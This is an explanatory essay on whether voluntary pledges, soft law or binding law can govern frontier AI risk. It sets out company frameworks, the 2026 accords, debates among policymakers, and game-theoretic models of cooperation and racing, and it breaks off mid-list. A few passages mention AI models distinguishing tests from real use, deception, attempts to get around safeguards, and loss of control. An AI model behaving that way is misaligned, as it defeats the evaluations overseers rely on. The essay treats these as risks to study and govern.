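# Can voluntary cooperation among developers, researchers and governments worldwide govern the risks of AI?

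## What voluntary governance of AI is and what it would have to achieve

Voluntary governance of AI is the attempt to limit the dangers of advanced AI through voluntary commitments, which are public promises about conduct that carry no legal penalty if broken. Companies publish safety policies and sign joint pledges, governments issue declarations, and researchers choose not to do certain work. A binding rule, by contrast, is a statute, regulation, treaty or enforceable contract whose breach has legal consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of the most capable systems were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the same practices into law.

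### The risks, and who can change them

People could use advanced AI systems to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. Another risk is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in some of them, such as working without supervision. Competition makes all these risks worse because a developer that stops to test can fall behind one that does not.

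Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of ability, have the most direct influence because they decide what to train, test and release. Publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall a model once they release it, and users can strip out its safeguards. Chip makers and cloud firms supply the computing power that training needs. Individual researchers choose what to work on and what to publish. Governments can regulate, fund and test AI, but many also see it as important to their economic and strategic standing, which gives them a reason to hurry.

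### From one company's policy to a treaty

Between a company's private resolution and international law there are several steps, here in order from the loosest to the most binding.

1. A company writes a policy for itself. Such a safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do on finding them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company is to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until its safeguards meet a set standard.
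2. Several companies make a joint pledge, as 16 did in the 2023 White House commitments. In the newest example, LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signers of ten "Dumfries House Principles".
3. Companies make a pledge and let outsiders check it. Six of them accepted independent audits in the 2026 White House accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported under the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.
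4. Companies sign a voluntary code that helps them satisfy a law. More than two dozen had signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by December 2025, as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act.
5. A legislature passes a statute. California's SB 53 obliges frontier developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
6. States conclude a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft text for governments that want to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability. It is a proposal only.

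The European code is voluntary, while the AI Act is law. A company that signs the code and then ignores it has broken a promise, but it still has the same duties under the Act as companies that never signed. The 2026 accord, described as "morally binding", is also voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), reputation, private contracts and pressure from other companies hold signers to voluntary commitments.

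Voluntary and binding commitments differ in what follows a breach. How a party entered has little to do with it, since states choose whether to sign treaties and companies choose whether to sign contracts. A legally binding agreement does not always have much practical force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI, and assumes that no member can switch off another's data centres. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is also much of the reason companies keep their pledges. Principles without legal force can also shape the law. The AI Act uses the definition of an AI system from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries whose AI principles *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes as soft, meaning not legally binding.

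### Why companies that want safety may still cut it

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, each close to finishing a powerful model. Three more months of testing would make either model much less likely to cause a disaster, and both boards want to do it. But whichever company releases first will win most of the customers.

If both companies test, they finish in the same order as they would have anyway, and the public gets two safer models. But if Birch tests, Alder can take the market by skipping the tests. If Birch skips them, Alder loses the market by testing, and the public is still exposed to Birch's untested model. Alder does better by skipping the tests in either case, and Birch's board reasons the same way. Both companies therefore release untested models and neither gains an advantage, although each would have preferred that both test.

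This is a collective action problem because all would gain from restraint, but each gains more by leaving it to the others. A company that benefits from its rivals' restraint without restraining itself is a free rider. When rivals keep cutting safety because each fears falling behind, they are in a race to the bottom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, gave an early account of AI safety in these terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They have in mind a narrow form of cooperation, in which companies still compete over products and research but each keeps its investment in safety above an acceptable level.

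The story depends partly on the assumption that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that in many industries latecomers do better, because they learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they argue that these companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Those pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers can hardly judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

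The story also assumes that Alder gains by skipping the tests whatever Birch does, and this assumption matters more for the value of promises. Under it, a promise from Birch changes nothing, even if Alder believes it. Askell and colleagues use a looser definition, in which each company thinks it is better off skipping the tests given what it expects the others to do. Suppose Alder fears a disaster enough that it would rather test alongside a careful Birch than win with an untested model. Alder then skips the tests only because it expects Birch to, and a believable promise could change what both companies do. Which version is closer to the real AI industry is an open question, and formal models of voluntary agreements depend on the answer.

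It is hard to believe that others will be careful when being wrong could have serious consequences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that for some risks, a party that complies alone puts itself at a disadvantage while barely reducing the danger. If a careless rival's system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, for example, one's own care does little to stop them. States might therefore cooperate only if they can verify each other's conduct. Fauchet (2026) argues more bluntly in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them", whether countries or companies. That is true of Alder and Birch as first described, but less clearly true of two companies that each want to be careful and are waiting for a reason to trust the other.

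### Four tests

The economist Scott Barrett set out what an agreement of this kind must achieve in his work on climate change, a collective action problem with a longer record than AI. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argued that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts in emissions. Meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy, he argued, but achieves little. Promises about AI must meet the same three conditions and also hold up over time.

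Voluntary governance depends on who joins. Customers and investors could move to AI developers that stay outside a pledge, much as polluting industries grow in countries that don't limit emissions when others do. How many parties must join depends on the risk. If a model can help someone make a weapon, a single developer outside the pledge may undo everyone else's precautions by publishing the weights of such a model. If a harm grows with the number of careless companies, a pledge that only some companies join still gives some protection. The six signers of the 2026 White House accord are all American. Seventeen Chinese developers made separate pledges in December 2024 through a Chinese industry alliance.

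Substance is whether a promise requires enough of those who make it. In 2015, almost every country belonged to the 1992 United Nations climate convention and compliance was perfect, but the convention required no one to cut emissions. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, suggested that 195 states may have been able to agree on the Paris Agreement because it, too, required so little of them. The same doubt applies to AI pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and a company can keep that promise by publishing a weak one. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and the action that follows when a model crosses one.

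Compliance is whether the parties do what they promised. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which required it to bring emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level, and in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above that target. Anyone could see this from published figures, but AI has no comparable figures. Outsiders know little about what happens inside AI companies. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a company could run every test it promised and still miss the ability it was looking for.

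Durability is whether a promise lasts when it becomes hard to keep. A record of keeping it while that was easy is poor evidence that it will last. In AI, keeping a promise can become hard quickly, because each new model may bring more danger to guard against and more money to lose by waiting. A company that wrote its own policy can also rewrite it overnight. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty. Their exit clauses deal mainly with a state that wants to leave while the goal is still unmet. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

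Meeting one of these tests can also make an agreement do worse on another. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb as a condition of staying in. This concession kept both countries in the treaty but reduced what the treaty achieved. Negotiators can reduce this tradeoff by letting each party take on a duty suited to its means, though they then have to judge whether each duty is meaningful.

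### Helping and being enough

People who argue about voluntary cooperation often mean different things by success. It can mean that promises make the risk lower than it would otherwise be, or that promises alone bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Suppose a pledge leads four of five developers to find and fix a dangerous ability in their models, while the fifth does nothing. The pledge has helped, since there are fewer dangerous models and perhaps more time to prepare, but it is not enough if the fifth model is all an attacker needs. No one has settled how low the risk would have to be, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable.

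Many people who favour voluntary measures make only the weaker claim. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that laboratories accept outside supervision by contract, and that investors, insurers and cloud providers require this as a condition of doing business with them. It argues that such contracts will bind only willing laboratories, so governments will still need licensing and sanctions. The heads of the leading developers do not appear to think promises are enough either. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role in it.

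### Why no single kind of evidence settles the question

Nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without their promises. A developer that tests its models after signing a pledge might have tested them anyway, to protect its customers or its reputation. Researchers therefore have to use indirect evidence, and every kind has a weakness. Game theory relies on assumptions about what the parties want, which nobody can measure well for AI. Laboratory experiments can randomly assign people to groups with and without promises, but the participants usually play for small sums. Field studies of other industries follow real companies, but those companies chose whether to join a programme. If the careful ones joined, the programme may have contributed nothing to their good record, a distortion known as a selection effect. Historical cases of scientific restraint are few and differ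 from AI in many ways. Audits of AI pledges are more directly relevant, but auditors can score only what companies disclose. The 2026 attempt to jointly slow AI development is the most relevant evidence, but it is only a few months old.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI and other technologies on six criteria from political theory, including accountability and resilience under stress. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers failed on four criteria, while the EU AI Act failed on none but was strained on three. The result favours law, but one person made all the ratings, before the pledges of autumn 2026. The voluntary commitments also cover the most capable systems, which may be the hardest to oversee under any arrangement, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether the commitments failed for that reason or because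 they were voluntary. The ratings also measure the quality of institutions, which is little evidence of whether anyone is safer. Evidence that statutes make people safer is also limited, as Bengio and colleagues judged the new legal requirements too recent for a detailed assessment of their effect on risk.

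## The arguments for shared values and voluntary cooperation, and the arguments for binding law

Few people in this dispute want only promises or only statutes. Most advocates of voluntary cooperation accept some law, and several advocates of law would start with promises. They disagree about which to rely on more while AI is changing quickly.

### Law is slow, and companies hold the knowledge

Soft law consists of measures that create expectations but that no court directly enforces, such as guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defended this approach to AI in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021). The pacing problem arises when a technology affects society faster than governments can write rules for it. About 15 years earlier, Marchant had heard people insist that only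 enforceable "hard" law could govern nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. AI may be even harder to legislate for because, as Marchant points out in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, it cuts across industries and agencies, and some of its risks fall within no existing regulator's remit.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute think tank, also blames Congress, which passes few technology bills and seldom revisits old ones. His paper *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that officials had never updated 68 per cent of federal regulations. He also doubts that Congress or its agencies have the expertise to govern modern technology firms. A developer usually learns what its model can do before any official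 does, so the people best able to design a precaution often work for the company that would have to take it. Thierer calls soft law the "second-best option", given that good legislation is unlikely.

Soft law can be enforced. Leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, and few scientists can do without those journals. But Marchant's own research shows that such enforcement is unusual. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Marchant also concedes in the Carnegie Council essay that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that cut their profits. Guidelines that ask developers to delay a model for testing have this problem.

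Soft law also depends on the existence or threat of hard law. Marchant expects makers of self-driving cars to follow private standards partly to avoid government regulation. Insurers can press a company to be careful because a court might hold it liable. A government that rules out regulation therefore weakens soft law too.

In a 2020 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer also accepted that soft law "simply will not cut it" for some threats, and that real existential threats will still need hard law. He thinks people use the term "existential threat" far too freely, so the disagreement with him is largely about whether advanced AI is one.

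### No government can legislate for the whole world

No world government exists to regulate AI, so any arrangement that covers every country must rest on consent. Thierer made this case in 2023 in the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He called a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work", because no major power will give up AI capabilities while its adversaries pursue them. He would rely instead on continuous communication among countries, developers and professional bodies. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen are much more supportive of regulation but reach a similar position in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. They think governments are moving too slowly toward international law with enforcement powers, and see soft law as the tool available in the meantime.

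If Thierer's reasoning is right, it also counts against promises. A government that refuses a treaty because its adversary might cheat has even less reason to trust the adversary's word. President Trump agreed with China in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. But a few days later, he explained that he did not want to cooperate too much because the United States was leading: "Why would I want to do anything?" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

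The need for consent applies much more to states than to companies. A state can regulate companies without their consent, including foreign ones that want to sell in its market. Such regulation would do little about a model that a foreign government builds for its own use or an open-weight model that people download from a server abroad.

### Many centres instead of one

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had maintained fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations, though any member could overuse them, without selling them off or handing them to a central authority. She later applied her work to climate change in *Polycentric Systems for Coping with Collective Action and Global Environmental Change* (2010). Under polycentric governance, many overlapping decision-making centres, from cities to international bodies,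 act on a problem without waiting for a global treaty. They can try different rules, copy what works and build trust. For AI, these centres might include companies, universities, insurers, professional bodies and national testing institutes.

The communities that lasted in Ostrom's studies, however, relied on more than goodwill. They knew who had a right to use the resource, watched each other and punished cheats, lightly at first and then more heavily. Monitoring is harder in AI, because a developer cannot see inside a rival's data centre the way a fisherman can see a neighbour's boat. A single violation can also do more damage, since one dangerous open-weight release can undo everyone else's precautions, while one boat that overfishes leaves most of the fish. Ostrom presented local action on climate as an addition to global efforts, and warned of free riding.

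Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants many centres for a different reason, his distrust of concentrated power. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argued that openly released models keep a few companies from controlling the technology, and that if AI is widespread, large institutions can use it to hold smaller malicious actors in check. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he objected to directing superintelligence centrally and wanted individuals to direct their own.

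This is a serious objection to some kinds of binding law. An agency that can block any model also decides who may build the most powerful technology in the world, and a government could use that power against its critics. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman make a similar complaint in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), about a bill that they say envisions comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. In one example of what worries them, an American export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The company then negotiated for two and a half weeks, with no established procedure, to get them released.

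Hassabis draws the opposite lesson from the same episode, that Washington needs proper rules instead of improvised orders. Statutes can restrain officials as well as companies, by setting criteria in advance and allowing appeals. Voluntary governance does not spread power widely either, since it leaves the main decisions to a few chief executives. On open release, Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could put dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control. Zuckerberg's answer depends on defenders with more computing power staying ahead of attackers, which may hold for hacking but fail for biological weapons.

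### Good practice spreads by example

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks competition can also push companies toward safety, which he calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes several ways this works: other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, responsible practices attract talented people whom rivals also want, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

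Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said so. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

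The mechanism works only if outsiders can see the practice. A job candidate can check whether a company publishes risk reports, but can hardly judge whether the testing behind them was thorough. Rivals therefore have most reason to copy practices that are visible and cheap, and less reason to copy a costly delay that nobody outside notices. Amodei doesn't say how many practices spread or what they cost the companies that adopted them. He also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on others but accelerates the whole field. The public may not gain if rivals copy the leader's speed along with its safeguards.

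Amodei himself calls the race to the bottom "very real" and now proposes legislation. The staff whose job choices drive the race to the top have also sought outside help. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes their letter asking the American government to support work on tools that could slow AI if necessary. Setting an example may still make laws easier to pass, since a legislature can more confidently require what a successful company already does.

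### Companies should police themselves

The Trump administration made the most direct case for self-regulation on 29 September 2026, when six companies signed the White House accord. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters. He promised never to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

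Besides having confidence in the companies, Sacks believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation and delay the benefits of AI, and that the country is in a potentially existential race with China (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, binding law would delay cures and perhaps leave a hostile state with the best AI. Slower innovation could also hurt safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need latitude to improve the safety and security of their models as well as their abilities.

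These reasons to fear bad law do not show that companies will police themselves well. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, questioned "so much faith in self-policing" just after AI companies had disclosed hacking incidents involving their models. Even the signers disagreed about what they had signed. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility of later law.

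### How far the values are shared

Trump said he had found "a lot of commonality" among the executives. Many arguments for voluntary cooperation similarly assume that the people who build and govern AI want broadly the same things and will act on them if someone brings them together.

In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of principles from companies, governments, international bodies and others, and sorted their contents by theme. No theme appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half.

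| Principle | Documents that include it, of 84 |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

The documents nevertheless differed on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. On avoiding harm, for instance, some focused mostly on general safety and security, while others singled out deliberate misuse such as cyberwarfare. Only 14 documents mentioned sustainability and only six mentioned solidarity, though these themes matter a great deal to particular groups. African and South American countries had produced none of the guidelines on their own, so the agreement on the five common principles is mostly among richer countries.

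Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, explained in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) why agreement of this kind may achieve little. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which doctors do use. But doctors share the aim of helping the patient and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, while AI developers work for companies whose interests can conflict with those of users and the public. Mittelstadt argued that AI development also lacked medicine's long professional history, its tested ways of turning principles into clinical decisions, and the licensing boards and courts that can end a doctor's career.

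One reply is that medicine had to build these institutions, and AI could do the same. The stem cell journals show that a research community can create a penalty without a statute. But part of what Mittelstadt admires in medicine is law, so following medicine's example would mean adopting binding rules as well as better professional norms.

Another reply is that cooperation needs less agreement than the phrase "shared values" suggests. Two rivals who disagree about privacy, democracy and the purpose of AI can both want to avoid losing control of it. Sharing values also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the imaginary Alder and Birch had the same values and still released untested models. The 84 guidelines are poor evidence of how much restraint companies can expect from each other, because a company can endorse transparency without deciding how much revenue it would give up for it.

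### The case for binding law

The main argument for binding law is that developers are competing, and a law can put the same burden on all of them, so that a careful company no longer loses by being careful. Hassabis writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that developers are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, argued with Geoffrey Hinton and other colleagues that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if dangerous abilities appear. They also asked companies to commit to specific precautions until such regulation was ready.

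A law protects careful companies only from competitors who must also obey it. Sacks's worry about China applies here, because an American statute could put every American company at the disadvantage that Alder faced alone.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares American reliance on voluntary frameworks to sandcastles, and asks whether the administration intends to build statutes on those frameworks or leave them unstable. But governments can change their minds too. Fortune reported that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg each telephoned Trump in May 2026 about an executive order on AI, and that their lobbying stopped him from signing it. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order. Thierer, however, complains that statutes are hard to change, which may also make it hard for legislators to correct a bad rule.

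Public consent is a separate matter from safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that developers make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". He wants legal liability and regulation. Beier and MacCarthy argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (2026) that many Americans distrust AI and that only swift legislation can restore their trust. Most of the people AI will affect, however, cannot vote in American elections. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that he supported calls for a UN body to govern AI. He also asked states to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

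Defenders of the 2026 accord can answer that an elected president negotiated it. A binding global treaty would not necessarily be more representative, because many of the governments that would write it are not democratic. Still, citizens in a democracy can vote out a legislator who writes a bad law, but not a company's board.

Finally, voluntary rules don't bind those who refuse them, who may be the most dangerous parties. A reckless company might improve its reputation by signing a pledge it does not intend to keep, but would gain nothing else. A law can compel such a company to comply, at least within the country that passes it. Other governments can respond to a state that refuses with sanctions, trade restrictions and, in the end, force. In the R Street Institute study, Thierer warns that an effort to remove one existential risk can create another, including war.

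### A plan that starts with promises and ends in law

Hassabis tried to combine the two approaches in the plan he published in July 2026. He wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency. Industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford expert staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

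At first, frontier developers would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually write some secret tests of its own so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Once the procedure had proved reliable, open and closed models from any country would have to pass it to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

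This plan answers several objections. Frequent updates deal with the slowness of law, market access gives foreign developers a reason to take part, and the voluntary phase lets testers learn before their verdicts have legal force. But until the plan becomes compulsory, developers can break their commitments, and the companies that must pass the tests would also pay for them. According to Axios, Amodei prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

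### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth running for faster medical progress. Much of it, though, depends on claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- Advocates of law believe that a careful company loses so much to careless rivals that it will eventually give way. Amodei believes that staff, customers and reputation can offset much of that loss.
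- Supporters of self-regulation expect companies that sign pledges to behave differently as a result. Sceptics expect them to sign what they were going to do anyway.
- Soft law writers think that pressure from journals, insurers and peers can replace legal penalties. Their critics think such pressure works mainly when a legal threat stands behind it.
- The two sides disagree about whether promises survive once keeping them costs serious money or a lead over rivals.
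- They disagree about whether legislators can write and revise good rules quickly enough, and about how much those rules would slow useful innovation.
- They disagree about how much damage a single company or country could do by staying out, and whether law would reach it any better than a promise.

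## When a voluntary agreement enforces itself: the game theory

The imaginary companies Alder and Birch chose only once whether to test. Real developers release one model after another, so if one breaks a promise, the others can respond in the next round. This makes possible a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep even though no outsider can punish a breach.

### Two rivals who meet again

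Suppose that Alder and Birch must each decide whether to test every new model. In each round, each company earns 3 if both test and 1 if both skip the tests. If only one skips, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They write R for the payoff when both keep the agreement (here 3), P for the payoff when both cheat (1) and T for the payoff from cheating alone (5).

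Each company now announces that it will test for as long as the other does, but will skip the tests forever if the other ever skips them. The force of this threat depends on how much a company cares about the next round compared with the present one. Let d be that weight, between 0 and 1. It is low if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

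d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, d must be at least 0.5 for the agreement to hold. A company with a d of 0.8 would keep the agreement, since keeping it is worth 15 and cheating is worth only 9. But if skipping the tests once would bring a nearly decisive lead, so that T is 20, d must be at least about 0.89. The same company would then cheat, since cheating would be worth 24 and keeping the agreement still 15.

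A self-enforcing agreement needs neither a court nor goodwill. Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each company expects the other never to cooperate, its best response is never to cooperate either. A promise can help by changing what the companies expect of each other.

The threat to race forever is weak because both companies would rather start again than carry it out. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argued that such a threat is not credible between parties who can renegotiate. He preferred a rule called Getting-Even, under which a cheater makes amends by keeping the agreement for as many rounds as it cheated, while the other side does not. If Birch cheats, Alder has good reason to insist on this, because it earns 5 instead of 3 while Birch makes amends. In this example, one round of amends deters one round of cheating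 if d is at least two-thirds. If T is 20, one round of amends deters nobody, because two rounds of honest testing bring at most 6.

### When cheating goes unseen

So far, Birch has learned of any cheating before the next round. If discovery takes L rounds, the cheater collects T in all of them, and the condition becomes

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a d of 0.8 and the original payoffs, the agreement survives a delay of three rounds, because 0.8 cubed is 0.512 and the threshold is 0.5. It fails with a delay of four rounds, because 0.8 to the fourth power is only 0.41. The larger the temptation, the shorter the delay the agreement can survive. A very patient company, with a d of 0.95, would keep to the agreement despite a delay of 13 rounds when T is 5, but only two rounds when T is 20.

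Faster detection can therefore make up for a lack of patience. If nobody would ever discover the cheating, no d below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation.

### More than two parties

A further problem with agreements among many parties is that some can stay out. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. Barrett's 1998 paper gives a simple version of the theory.

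Suppose a party that exercises restraint gives up c, and every party, including that one, gains b. With ten parties, b = 1 and c = 3.5, the only party to exercise restraint has a net loss of 2.5. If all ten exercise restraint, each has a net gain of 6.5, for a total of 65.

Each of k signers gains kb − c, so the smallest group that benefits from its own restraint has four members. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left loses its gain of 0.5. A fifth party has no reason to join, because it already receives 4 from the signers' restraint and would gain only 1.5 as a member. The result is four signers who gain 0.5 each and six free riders who gain 4 each, for a total of 26, compared with 65 if all ten signed.

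Changing the benefit while keeping the cost at 3.5 shows a discouraging pattern.

| Benefit to each party (b) | Signers, of ten | Total gain | Total gain if all joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 3 | 2 | 53 | 265 |

Participation falls from almost everyone to a few as the potential gains from cooperation grow. Barrett proved more generally that a self-enforcing agreement can include every country only when the total gains from cooperation are small. A long list of signatories may therefore be a sign that a pledge achieves little.

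Repeating the game does not solve this problem. If one of ten cooperating parties cheated, the other nine could punish it only by abandoning restraint themselves, which would leave each of them 5.5 worse off. The cheater knows they would rather overlook the offence.

Barrett also worked out what happens if every signer does exactly what it promised, and in an example like this one he found the same limit, because parties gain by never signing. This weakens the case for treaties as well as for pledges, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with this through restrictions on trade between members and non-members. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable measure.

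In the theory, small groups have better prospects, and two parties can always sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough. The theory treats all parties as identical, but in AI a pact between the two leading developers might achieve more than a pact among eight that lag behind. Barrett warned against applying the theory carelessly to companies. Companies can often put their cooperation into a contract that courts will enforce, but where competition law forbids them to cooperate, they may be unable to negotiate openly.

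### A race with no agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, shows the incentive that promises would have to overcome. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of ability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by choosing less safety. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time.

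Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own level, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when ability and safety vary over the same range.

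| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility raises the risk in all the cases shown. So does adding teams, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. More teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects success to leave it worse off, given the risk of disaster.

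More surprisingly, teams are safest when they have no information, because a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. These teams choose only once and have no agreement to enforce, so the result does not directly contradict the case for faster detection. Under an agreement, information about a rival also makes it possible to punish violations. If developers had promised to run certain tests, inspectors could reduce the danger by reporting whether each developer ran them, but not how capable its models are. Inspectors could hardly keep capability secret if the promise were to limit capability itself.

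### When the obstacle is trust

Cheating alone is tempting in all these examples, but not in the earlier case where Alder would rather test alongside a careful Birch than win with an untested model. If such a win is worth only 2 to Alder, no punishment is necessary, but Alder must be confident enough in Birch. If Alder thinks Birch will test with probability p, testing is worth 3p and skipping is worth 1 + p, so Alder tests when p is at least one-half. If testing alone left Alder with −3 instead of 0, p would have to be at least 0.8.

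Askell and colleagues named five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to one of the numbers in this example:

- High trust: each company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate (a higher p).
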